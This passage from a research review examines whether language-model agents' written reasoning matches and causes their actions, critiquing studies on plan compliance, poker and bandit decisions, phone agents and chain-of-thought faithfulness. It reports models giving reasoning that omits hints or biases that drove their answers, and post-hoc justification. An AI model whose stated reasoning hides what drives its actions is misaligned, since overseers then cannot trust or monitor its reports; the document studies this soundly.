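Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, avoided this problem by using repeated attempts at the same task by the same model. They used the same ranking score as Lu and colleagues, known as AUROC, which compares pairs of failed and successful runs and gives 50% for guessing. This score splits into two parts:

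A_pool = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross

A_within compares attempts at the same task by the same model, A_cross covers all other pairs of runs, and w is the share of pairs that come from the same task and model. In the data, w was below 0.07%, so the usual pooled score barely measures the ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

In one example, an agent solved one Django task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that uses only these success rates scores 90% when the attempts at both tasks are pooled. Within either task it scores 50%, because it rates all ten attempts the same.

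Run length also predicted failure better across pooled tasks than within a task. On one set of 5,000 runs, a predictor based on length in the first ten turns did better than a probe of the model's internal activations when tasks were pooled, but scored only 50.2% to 50.3% within a task. Predictors with more features, including repetition and error messages, scored 54% within a task after five turns and 65% after 20 on runs with older Llama models. On 67,074 runs with a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder, they stayed at about 50% for the first 20 turns. None of these features compares a thought with the action after it, so the results don't rule out a useful coherence score. But they show that a coherence score tested only on pooled tasks could look useful just by identifying the hard tasks.

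*AgentProcessBench* (2026) comes closer to judging individual steps. Among its 1,000 runs, the failed ones had a higher share of incorrect steps than the successful ones, although an incorrect step can still be coherent. Across models, the share of correct steps was only roughly related to success. A small version of Qwen3 had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps.

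### Plans set in the prompt

Another way to study coherence over many steps is to compare a whole run with a plan, as Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) did in *From Plan to Action* for 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four models. The plan came from the prompt, so they measured how well agents follow instructions rather than whether agents do what they say they will do.

The standard plan has four phases: navigation (finding the relevant code), reproduction (writing a test that shows the bug), patching and validation (checking the patch with newly written tests). A program assigns each action to a phase. If Φ is the set of planned phases and S the set of phases that appear in the run, the measures are:

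- Phase compliance, PPC = |Φ ∩ S| / |Φ|, is the share of planned phases that the agent performs.
- Order compliance, POC, is the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- Phase fidelity, PPF = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ S|, falls when the agent adds phases outside the plan.
- Overall compliance, PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3), is their geometric mean.

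In the invented repair run from the start of this report, the agent opened the source file, edited it, ran an existing test and submitted. It performed two of the four phases in the right order, and running an existing test falls outside the standard plan, so PPC = 0.5, POC = 0.5, PPF = 0.8 and PC ≈ 0.58. Like Bouzenia and Pradel's action categories, these measures do not capture the mismatch over which test to run. However, coding only the type of action makes the phases easy to label. Two people and the program agreed almost perfectly on 320 actions (kappa = 0.99).

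Liu and colleagues ran the agents under eight conditions:

| Condition | Plan in the prompt | Tasks solved, compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate | – |
| No plan | None | Fewer with all four models |
| No reproduction | Navigate, patch, validate | Fewer with all four models |
| No validation | Navigate, reproduce, patch | Far fewer with GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer with DeepSeek-V3 |
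| Existing tests added | Standard plan, with existing tests run at the start and end | Slightly fewer with Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, a larger drop with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary added | Standard plan, then a summary of the changes | Little change, except a large drop with DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reordered | Navigate, patch, reproduce, validate | Slightly more with DeepSeek-V3 (196 instead of 191), fewer with Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini |
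| Reminders | Standard plan, repeated every five steps | More with all four models |

These comparisons are good evidence that the plan affects success, because the researchers changed the plan and kept the tasks the same. They are weaker evidence that compliance affects success, because the agents determined how closely they followed the plan. Under the standard plan, Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032) complied more in successful runs than in failed ones. DeepSeek-V3 also complied more in successful runs, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.60). GPT-5 mini complied slightly more in failed runs (p = 0.285). The tests therefore support an association for only two of the four agents, although Liu and colleagues conclude that following the plan helps all of them.

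Task difficulty can distort the comparison. GPT-5 mini, for example, often skipped reproduction on easy tasks and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, which it was also more likely to fail. With DeepSeek-R1, a technical fault may have contributed to the association in some conditions. When the prompt omitted reproduction, the model wrote tool calls in the wrong format in 349 runs, and many of these ended early. A run that ends early will miss phases of the plan and fail, even if the missing phases did not cause the failure.

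Following the plan sometimes did harm. In some tasks that agents solved only without a plan, the standard plan had led them to write a faulty reproduction test and then repeatedly change the patch to pass it. Chance also played a large part in these differences. GPT-5 mini solved 34 tasks without a plan that it had failed with the standard plan, but only four remained when Liu and colleagues limited the comparison to tasks with the same outcome in three standard runs.

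An agent can also follow a plan closely without becoming much more successful. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, gave agents plans that differed only in which of two pieces of information to look up first. In simulated retail tasks, one model looked up item A first in 91% of cases when the plan put A first, 0.3% when the plan put B first, and 85% without a plan. Removing the A-first plan therefore changed little, even though the model followed both plans closely. In 1,080 complete runs across several kinds of task, the plans changed success rates by between −19.4 and +8.3 percentage points, and none of the differences in the retail and airline tasks was clearly distinguishable from zero.

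### Plans that agents write themselves

Plans written by the agent are closer to the thoughts that coders compare with actions. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write a plan and then work through the task in an ordinary ReAct loop with the plan in view. A program checked whether the agent performed the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. On three of the four benchmarks, agents kept to their plans in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model. (The paper's summary gives 22% to 45%, but its table contains lower figures.)

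Longer plans failed more often, partly because each extra step is another chance to fail, which is also why longer runs contain more mismatches. An agent with an 80% chance of carrying out each step would complete about 37% of plans with four or five steps and 23% of plans with six or seven. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 came close to these rates, at 37% and 21%. The other two models' rates fell more steeply, to 10% and 5% for plans with six or seven steps.

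Oota and colleagues also built versions of the agent that enforce the plan. On ALFWorld, the best version raised DeepSeek-V4's success from 48% to 92%, but it tries several plans and selects the most promising run. A simpler version, which follows one plan without revising it, reached 56%. With Qwen3.6, the simpler version raised success only from 54% to 55%. These results compare different agent designs, so they don't show whether an ordinary agent is more likely to succeed when it keeps to its plan. A model judge's ratings of plan quality were also only weakly correlated with success, with correlations of at most 0.18.

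The labels add further uncertainty. On 100 ALFWorld runs, the program's kappa with two human coders was 0.31 and 0.34, and the coders' kappa with each other was 0.35. This much disagreement about whether an agent kept to its plan could make a real link between coherence and success look weak.

*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) studies agents in which one part sets a sub-goal and another chooses the actions. In 31% of failed runs, a language model judged that the actions did not pursue the sub-goal. This may help developers find faults, but we can't tell whether such mismatches predict failure without knowing how often they occur in successful runs. If that rate were also 31%, a mismatch would give no warning of failure.

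### What a coherence score could add

Flagging every RepairAgent run that contains a mismatch would catch 40% of failures and wrongly flag 10% of successes, which gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.4 − 0.1) / 2 = 65% across the 40 runs. Run length would predict failure better once the runs are over, because most failed runs continued to the step limit or close to it, but by then a warning is of little use. Repetition also looks more promising than mismatches in this sample, although part of the difference between failed and successful runs comes from the failed ones lasting longer.

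An agent's stated confidence is another simple alternative to coherence as a predictor of failure. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked research agents to rate their confidence at every step. The final rating predicted failure with an average AUROC of 85%, but halfway through a run, no measure of uncertainty exceeded 60%. Combining five measures was no better than using confidence alone. The paper attributes the weak early results partly to agents changing direction, which happened in 87% of runs on one benchmark. A doubtful line of search often doesn't matter if the agent later abandons it, and the same could be true of an early mismatch between reasoning and action.

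Tests that use the first half of a run, as Lu and colleagues did with AutoTraceGT's categories, also give the predictor information it would not have in practice. Nobody knows where the halfway point is until the run ends, so the amount of text in the first half can reveal the run's final length. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this effect with another predictor, which scored 63% when given the first quarter of each run but 57% when given a similar, fixed number of turns.

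As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether thought-action mismatches improve a prediction of failure that already uses run length and repetition, with the task and model held fixed. The improvement is likely to be small early in a run because mismatches are rare. At RepairAgent's rate of 1.4% per step, about 13% of runs would contain a mismatch in the first ten steps, and a score based on mismatches could not distinguish among the other 87%. Even at 3.5%, the rate in OpenHands' failed runs, about 70% would contain none in those ten steps.

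## Where stated reasoning and action come apart

A thought usually contains reasons as well as a decision, so an agent can go wrong in two places on the way to an action. Its stated conclusion may not follow from its reasons, or its action may not carry out its stated conclusion:

reasoning → stated conclusion → executed action

Coders who look for mismatches mainly check whether the agent's action matches its conclusion. In the invented umbrella run, the agent decided to check for duplicate rows but added up the February sales instead, so the failure came after the conclusion. Suppose it had written "Leeds and York are close and I haven't checked for duplicates, so I'll answer now" and then answered. Bouzenia and Pradel's scheme would count that action as aligned, even though the agent's reasons support checking rather than answering.

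In most transcripts, it is hard to judge whether an agent's decision follows from its reasoning, because people can disagree about which decision a set of reasons supports. It is easier when a formula determines the decision. If an agent writes down two numbers and a rule for comparing them, a program can apply the rule and check whether the agent's decision matches the result. If the program can also calculate the correct numbers, it can distinguish a bad estimate from a bad inference. Several researchers have therefore studied whether decisions follow from reasoning in games and other tasks with a known right answer.

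### Saying and doing in poker

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em poker at tables where the same model filled all four seats. At each turn, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet), check (pass when there is no bet to match) or raise. The study relies on two quantities. Equity is roughly the player's chance of winning the pot, which a program estimated from 500 simulations per decision. Pot odds measure the price of staying in:

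pot odds = amount to call / (pot + amount to call)

If the pot holds 50 chips and a call costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. Ignoring later bets, a call makes money on average if the player's equity is higher than that.

Wang first measured whether the agents did what they said they would do. The prompt for one seat asked the model to reason step by step, write its decision on a separate line marked "DECISION", and then give the action in a format the poker program could read. To find the stated conclusion, Wang compared searching the free text for phrases with reading the "DECISION" line.

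| Model | Mismatch, free text | Free-text conclusion found | Mismatch, tag | Tag found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | – | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

The free-text search looked for phrases such as "should raise" and "best to call" and took the last one it found. But players often mention actions that they then reject. For example, the search would find a call in "It might be best to call, but a raise wins more". If the agent then raised, as it had said it would, the program would record a mismatch.

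Wang's conclusion that most of the apparent inconsistency came from the method of reading the conclusion is convincing, but the comparison is less direct than it looks. The confidence intervals imply that Haiku's free-text figure comes from about 190 decisions and its tag figure from about 1,900, so the two sets of responses must differ, and the prompts may have differed too.

The tag also makes consistency easy, because the model writes "raise" on one line and has to repeat it almost immediately. A programming agent that decides to fix a loop has to turn that decision into an edit, which leaves much more room for error. The rates below 2% show that these models rarely contradict a decision they have just written in the same words as the action. They are weaker evidence about DeepSeek-Reasoner, because 38% of its responses ended before it wrote the tag.

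### From the numbers to the decision

Wang tested the step from reasoning to conclusion separately by having the model write its estimate of equity, the pot odds, a rule and its decision on four labelled lines. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call.

In one decision, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The threshold for raising was therefore 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217. Haiku's equity estimate was well above this, so the rule implied a raise, but Haiku called. It also wrote that a call would be profitable and that "Raising is not justified given the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents."

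Haiku's claim that the call was profitable was correct. With a pot of 50 chips and a call of 10, it would earn 0.42 × 60 − 10 = 15.2 chips on average. But under the rule, the decision depends on whether equity exceeds the threshold, not on whether a call would make money. A coder who compared only the decision with the action would find nothing wrong, because the failure occurred earlier, when Haiku wrote "call" as its decision.

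Across 1,928 readable responses, Haiku's action differed from the one that the program recommended 731 times. In 653 of these cases, all four lines were readable, and Wang could look for the source of the error:

| Source of error | Share of the 653 errors |
|---|---|
| Haiku's estimate of equity was off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% |
| The estimate was reasonable, but the decision did not follow from the rule | 33.4% |
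| The numbers were close to a threshold | 28.8% |

In 217 of the 218 misapplications of the rule, the rule implied a raise and Haiku called, checked or folded. Few were borderline, since the stated equity exceeded the threshold for raising by 0.19 on average. Wang argues that Haiku must tend towards caution, because a model that was simply bad at comparing numbers would err about equally in both directions.

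That argument depends on how often the rule implied each action. Raising is the boldest option, so every departure from a raise counts as cautious, and the rule implies a raise very often. When nobody has bet, a call costs nothing and the pot odds are 0, so the rule requires a raise with any hand whose equity is above 0.05. A good player would often check such a hand, so some of Haiku's misapplications may be better plays than the ones the rule implied. The 99.5% would be more informative if reported with the rate at which Haiku broke the rule when it implied a fold.

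The prompt also dictated the rule's wording, so Wang is generous to call the rule Haiku's own. Haiku had to copy the rule whether or not its decision relied on it. The test therefore resembles Liu and colleagues' study of plans in the prompt, which measured how well agents follow instructions. In the published example, Haiku's remark about marginal strength comes after the decision line. Models generate text in order, so the remark cannot have produced the decision, although the same consideration may have influenced it.

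Wang then tested a stricter instruction, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats, and to raise above the threshold "even with a weak-looking hand". In a new run with two seats for each version of the prompt, misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the program's recommendations rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Haiku could evidently apply the rule more often than it did by default. The test doesn't show that hedging caused the earlier errors, because the new instruction both banned caveats and required the raise. Of the remaining misapplications, 96.4% were still cautious.

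DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in 3.1% of readable decisions, compared with 11.3% for Haiku in the original run. About half of its errors came from poor equity estimates, and the estimates that were far off were usually too low. DeepSeek-Reasoner writes a long reasoning trace before the four lines, so it may have made its decision there and then reported numbers that fit. In that case, the four lines would be consistent without showing how the model reached its decision.

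### The knowing-doing gap

An older, widely discussed result seems at first to contradict the poker figures. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) describe a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model works out what it should do and then does something else. They tested Google's Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from 2024, on bandit problems, where a player repeatedly chooses among buttons with unknown average rewards. The player has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others.

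The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm is a standard solution. It gives each button a value and selects the highest. In a common version,

value = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the player has pressed this button. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. Suppose green has averaged 0.5 over eight presses and blue gave 0.3 on its only press. Green's value is 0.5 + 0.74 = 1.24 and blue's is 0.3 + 2.10 = 2.40, so blue comes first. A button that nobody has pressed takes priority over both.

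The researchers asked Gemma to write out the algorithm, calculate the values and act on them, for 50 presses in each of 64 problems. A program counted the calculation as correct if it gave the highest value to the right button. It classed the action as optimal if Gemma pressed that button, and as greedy if Gemma pressed the one with the highest value among those it had already tried. The latest version of the paper gives these percentages:

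| Calculation | Greedy action | Optimal action | Other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Incorrect | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The paper reports that 87% of calculations were correct and that 58% of the actions following them were greedy. An earlier version, by Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), also reported that 21% of the actions following correct calculations were optimal. But the 58% and 21% must be shares of all decisions, because the table's six cells add up to 100% apart from rounding. The row for correct calculations also adds up to 90.3%, not 87%. Among decisions with a correct calculation, 64% (58.1 / 90.3) were greedy and 24% were optimal. The paper's introduction also gives the 64% figure.

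By either calculation, Gemma usually failed to press the button that was best according to its own numbers. This failure is narrow because, under the definitions used, the greedy and optimal actions can differ only while some buttons remain untried. The test therefore mostly measures whether Gemma would try a new button. In a related experiment, Schmied and colleagues had the models try every button at the start, and Gemma 2 27B did almost as well as the UCB algorithm.

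Staying with familiar buttons sometimes worked well. With 20 buttons and only 50 presses, the 9B and 27B Gemma models lost less reward than UCB, which used many of its presses to explore. The researchers attribute this to the short runs, and UCB would presumably have overtaken the models in longer ones.

The program compared Gemma's calculation directly with its action, so it is unclear whether Gemma drew a conclusion that didn't follow from its calculation or failed to act on its conclusion. After calculating that red had the highest value, for example, it could have written "green has paid best, so I choose green" and pressed green, or written "I choose red" and still pressed green. The poker results make the first explanation more likely, because the models there almost always carried out their stated decisions. However, those were newer models playing a different game, so settling the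 question requires reading what Gemma wrote between the calculation and the action.

The program that read the actions may also have added to the "other" column, because it pressed a random button whenever it could not find a valid action in Gemma's answer.

### Agents that operate phones

Poker and bandit players can choose an action by writing one word, whereas an agent that operates a phone has to find the right place on the screen. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, tested six such agents on three collections of phone tasks in which the right action for each step was known. They scored every step twice. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the agent's action is correct. Ground-truth alignment (GTA) is 1 if the action implied by the agent's thought is correct. This gives four possible outcomes:

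| | Correct action (EM = 1) | Wrong action (EM = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Thought implies the correct action (GTA = 1) | Ideal | Execution gap |
| Thought implies another action (GTA = 0) | Reasoning gap | Both wrong |

The next table shows the two gaps as percentages of all steps. AITZ and AndroidControl are collections of Android tasks, and CAGUI consists of tasks in Chinese apps.

| Agent | AITZ, execution | AITZ, reasoning | CAGUI, execution | CAGUI, reasoning | AndroidControl, execution | AndroidControl, reasoning |
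|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 3.5 | 9.4 | 2.3 | 8.1 | 8.7 | 3.4 |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 7.7 | 9.4 | 9.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 8.5 | 10.6 | 10.4 | 2.4 | 9.2 | 2.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 11.9 | 4.7 | 15.3 | 2.1 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 10.3 | 5.1 | 21.8 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 4.7 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 12.2 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 2.6 | 10.4 | 6.2 |

The execution gap was the larger of the two gaps in 14 of the 18 combinations of agent and collection. It arises mostly when agents turn a conclusion into an action, a step they performed almost perfectly in poker. For example, an agent may decide to tap the right button and then give coordinates that miss it. Execution gaps were largest on CAGUI for agents without training on Chinese apps, which suggests that locating things on unfamiliar screens was part of the problem. Agents therefore seem to do what they say less reliably when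 the words are harder to turn into an action.

However, Dong and colleagues used a model to infer which action each thought implied, and its mistakes could account for many of the gaps. Its answers matched human labels in 77% to 94% of cases, depending on the agent and collection. Each mistake changes the GTA score, so it either creates a gap or hides one.

For UI-TARS-1.5-7B on AndroidControl, the judging model disagreed with people on 7.1% of the checked steps, and the study counted gaps between reasoning and action in 10.9% of all steps. If the judging model made mistakes at the same rate on all steps, the true share of gaps would be only about 4.5%. On AITZ, it misjudged 23% of AgentCPM-GUI's checked thoughts, but the study counted gaps in only 13% of that agent's steps. An error rate of 23% would have produced a higher count even if there had been no real gaps. The checked steps must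 therefore have been harder to judge than the rest, so the error rate across all steps is unknown.

AgentCPM-GUI-8B, one of the agents in the study, judged the thoughts. It saw the screenshot along with each thought, since a phrase like "the confirm button below" means little without the screen. But when the correct action was obvious from the screen, the model may have chosen it even if the thought was vague or wrong.

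The paper's own example of a reasoning gap shows another difficulty. A user wanted to listen to podcasts in the New York Times app. The agent decided to return to the homepage and wrote that it would click the back button in the top left corner. It then pressed the phone's system back button, which the collection lists as the correct action. The thought received a score of 0, presumably because tapping the corner and pressing the system button are different commands, though most people would say the agent did what it meant to do.

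Dong and colleagues report that larger versions of UI-TARS had smaller gaps, but that even the 72B versions had execution gaps above 10% on AndroidControl. This is hard to reconcile with their table, which lists gaps of about 9% for the 7B versions on the same collection, so the effect of size is uncertain.

### Reasoning models and newer models

Two studies from 2026 give a better idea of how the gap between knowing and acting has changed. Both ask a model what it knows in one prompt and observe what it does in another. A difference between its answer and its action is not what coders call a mismatch, because the model may have thought something else just before it acted.

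Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested whether 18 models could tell when a task requires an outside tool. Some of the benchmark's 1,076 tasks, such as looking up live data, need tools for every part, and others, such as translation, need none. Mixed tasks combine the two, for example by asking for the capital of France and today's weather there. In one test, each model listed the tools it would need without using them, and in another it carried out the task.

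The table shows how often some of the models made the correct judgement but then used the wrong set of tools, as a percentage of all tasks of that type.

| Model | Tools needed | Mixed | No tools needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, instruction version | 43.9 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 4.3 | 4.2 | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.5 | 33.2 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.5 | 8.4 | 25.4 |
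| GPT-4o | 19.4 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5 | 20.7 | 73.6 | 38.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.4 | 57.3 | 45.5 |

When tools were necessary, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B almost closed the gap. Li and colleagues also subtract the opposite failure, in which a model misjudges the task but uses the right tools anyway. On that measure, the gap fell from 42.6 to 2.0 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, had the largest gap in this category, so reasoning alone can't explain the improvement. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a later model from the same company, had a much smaller gap.

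On the mixed tasks, GPT-5.5 was much better than GPT-4o at judging what it needed, but only slightly better at acting on that judgement. It judged 70.9% of the tasks correctly, compared with 5.7% for GPT-4o. Among the tasks each model judged correctly, GPT-5.5 used the wrong tools in 81% and GPT-4o in 86%. Across all the mixed tasks, GPT-5.5 judged correctly and then acted wrongly far more often than GPT-4o, because it made many more correct judgements.

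Using the wrong set of tools often did little harm. GPT-5.5 still completed 85% of the mixed tasks. Many of the errors on tasks that needed no tools were unnecessary calls, which waste time and money but are much milder failures than folding a winning hand. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified 45% of these tasks as needing no tools and then used at least one tool in nearly all of that 45%, yet it completed 96% of all the no-tool tasks.

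*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) examines repeated games against an opponent that chose each action with a fixed probability. The model saw the history of play and the payoffs. In separate prompts, it estimated the opponent's probabilities and chose an action. The paper then calculates the best response, which is the action with the highest expected payoff given the model's own estimate.

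Suppose action A yields 8 if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while action B yields 4 if the opponent plays A and 6 if the opponent plays B. A model that expects the opponent to play A 70% of the time should choose A, because it yields 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 on average, compared with 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6 for B.

GPT-5.4 mini answered without writing out any reasoning. In games with two actions, it chose an action with a lower expected payoff than the best response to its estimates in only 8.5% of trials. With three actions, it did so in 28.1%. Some increase is expected, since each extra option is another chance to choose badly. But if each option other than the best one had an 8.5% chance of being chosen by mistake, the rate would be only about 17%. Close decisions are also more common with three options, which may account for some of the rest.

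Older open-weight models did worse even with two actions. For Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B, the researchers also estimated beliefs from the models' internal activations. Acting on these beliefs would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games. This figure includes very small gains. The researchers compared the best response with the probabilities the model assigned to each action, so even a model that chose the best action 90% of the time would have had room to improve. The size of the loss is more informative than how often it occurred. Llama's play covered only 34% of the distance between random and perfect play.

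Part of Llama's problem was a bias towards the action labelled "A", which had little to do with what it believed. It often gave "A" a probability above 0.9 when that was the best response, but was much less decisive when the best response was "B". It still favoured "A" when the researchers changed the order of the labels. GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards "B". The bias was mostly absent in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could write out their reasoning before choosing. Sobotka and colleagues compare two and three actions only for GPT-5.4 mini, so it is unknown whether the gap also returns in models that reason first.

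### How extraction can create a mismatch

The poker and phone studies have a direct lesson for anyone who codes transcripts. Every mistake in identifying the stated conclusion can look like a mistake by the agent. If the true mismatch rate is m and coders misread a share e of the conclusions, they will count roughly

m(1 − e) + (1 − m)e

mismatches. The formula assumes that misreading a conclusion always reverses the label. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the tag gives m = 1.8%, and a program that misread 21% of the conclusions would report about 22%, as Wang's free-text search did.

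Because mismatches are rare, even careful coders can report many false ones. RepairAgent's mismatch rate was about 1.4%. If that were the true rate and coders misread 2% of the conclusions, they would report a rate of 3.3%, and about six in ten of their mismatches would be false. They could remove many of these by rereading every pair marked as a mismatch, which is feasible when there are only a few dozen.

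A codebook should therefore define the stated conclusion before it defines a mismatch. One workable definition is the last action the agent commits to before it acts, excluding options it considers and rejects. If the agent never commits to an action, coders should record that there is no stated conclusion instead of guessing one, and report how often this happens. Wang's free-text search found a conclusion in only about half of Haiku's responses, and a mismatch rate for that half may not apply to the rest.

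The codebook also has to specify how closely an action must match the stated reasoning. The agent in the New York Times app did what it said if the rule compares purposes, but not if it compares commands. Either rule can be useful, but a study that compares commands will report more mismatches from the same transcripts.

Coders can err in the other direction if they see the action while reading the thought. A vague sentence such as "I'll check the results" seems to fit almost any command once the reader knows which command came next. It would be better to hide the action until the coder has written down the conclusion. This is close to the forward simulation test described earlier.

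Researchers who run their own agents can avoid much of this work by asking the agent for an explicit decision line, as Wang recommends, though the request may change the agent's behaviour and doesn't help with existing transcripts. The line should also be specific enough to check against the action. In the invented repair run, "DECISION: run a test" would match the action even though the agent ran the wrong test, so the line would have to name `test_mixed_units` for the mismatch to show.

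## Whether the written reasoning causes the action

A transcript records a single run, so it can't show whether the agent would have acted differently after a different thought. In step 2 of the invented repair run, the transcript would be the same whether the agent relied on its diagnosis or would have moved the `return` regardless of what it wrote.

The order of events doesn't settle the matter. The thought comes before the action, but the model's internal computation may already favour the action when the model starts to write, and the thought may then only supply reasons for it. Researchers call this post-hoc reasoning. The causal claim is about a comparison between two probabilities,

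P(a | h, t) and P(a | h, t′)

where a is the action, h is the history before it, t is the thought the agent wrote and t′ is a different thought. If the two are equal for every t′, the thought made no difference. The transcript contains only t, so researchers have to supply t′ themselves and run the model again.

### Ways to intervene

| Intervention | What researchers do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
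| Remove | Have the agent act without writing any reasoning | The agent also loses its usual format and may behave oddly for that reason |
| Replace with filler | Put dots or other uninformative text where the reasoning would be | The model has rarely seen such text in training |
| Edit | Change a number, a premise or a conclusion | The model may notice the change, or may just repeat an inserted conclusion |
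| Swap | Insert reasoning from another case | The inserted text may describe another situation as well as recommend another action |
| Force an early action | Stop the reasoning partway and require an action | The agent would normally have gone on reasoning |

Removing the reasoning is the simplest test, but it can exaggerate how much the content matters. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model had to decide whether to intervene or hold back. Without any reasoning it intervened almost every time, so its decisions appeared to depend heavily on what it wrote. The researchers then compared prompts containing the first half of the original reasoning with prompts containing neutral filler. The partial reasoning brought the decisions closer to those made with full reasoning, which shows that the content had a modest influence. Much of the effect of removing the reasoning came from the missing format.

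### Early tests on single questions

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in the multiple-choice example questions in the prompt so that the correct answer always had the same letter. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. The reasoning left out a cause of the answer, but it may still have affected the answer, since the pattern could have led the models to write a biased argument that then led them to the wrong letter.

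In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed or altered a model's written reasoning to see whether its answers changed. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On three sets of school science questions, the model gave the same answer with and without its reasoning more than 90% of the time. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. The researchers also inserted mistakes into the reasoning. In one problem, they changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no better accuracy than leaving it out, and paraphrasing it did little harm, so the benefit seems to have come from the reasoning's content.

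In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to questions, such as a statement that the answer was C, and checked whether reasoning models that used a hint acknowledged it. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The models would often have chosen another answer without the hint, so most of their explanations left out something that affected the answer.

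Researchers dispute whether such an omission makes the reasoning unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that it may only make the reasoning incomplete, because any short text must leave out much of what a model computes. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. Models also mentioned the hint more often when given larger token budgets, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava's objection is fair, because a hint test can show that a cause is missing from the text, but finding out what effect the text has requires intervening on it.

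### Placebo and edited thoughts in ALFWorld

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* tested placebo thoughts in agents, using ALFWorld, the simulated household that Yao and colleagues had used for ReAct. A ReAct prompt contains worked examples with thoughts such as "Now I find a spraybottle (2). Next, I need to take it." In the placebo version, a stock phrase that contained nothing about the task replaced these thoughts.

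| Model | Tasks | Success with ordinary thoughts in the examples | Success with placebo thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 134 | 27.6% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 134 | 44.7% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 60 | 23.3% | 36.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | 56.6% | 30% |

They concluded that the content of the thoughts had little influence on success. That fits the results for the GPT-3.5 models, and GPT-4's gain of eight tasks out of 60 could easily be chance. It doesn't fit the results for Claude 3 Opus, which had the highest success rate with ordinary thoughts and solved 16 fewer tasks with placebos.

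The placebos also replaced only the thoughts in the examples, and the agents still wrote their own. The experiment therefore tests which examples help an agent, not whether a particular thought produced a particular action. The same researchers found that the simulator rejected the next action after 40% of GPT-3.5-Instruct's thoughts and 80% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. These models were evidently poor at turning a thought into a workable command.

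In *ReflAct*, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) changed the thought immediately before an action and recorded the probability of each possible next action. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B had to heat an apple and throw it away, and had just opened the microwave. With no thought, heating the apple was the most likely action, but others remained possible. A relevant thought concentrated the probability on suitable actions. Thoughts with wrong or conflicting information made unsuitable actions more likely.

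Over 134 tasks, writing a thought reduced the average entropy of the next action from 1.23 to 0.30, where entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. The action is therefore much easier to predict after the thought. This is weaker evidence that the thought causes the action, because a thought that ends by naming the next action would have this effect even if the model had already favoured that action.

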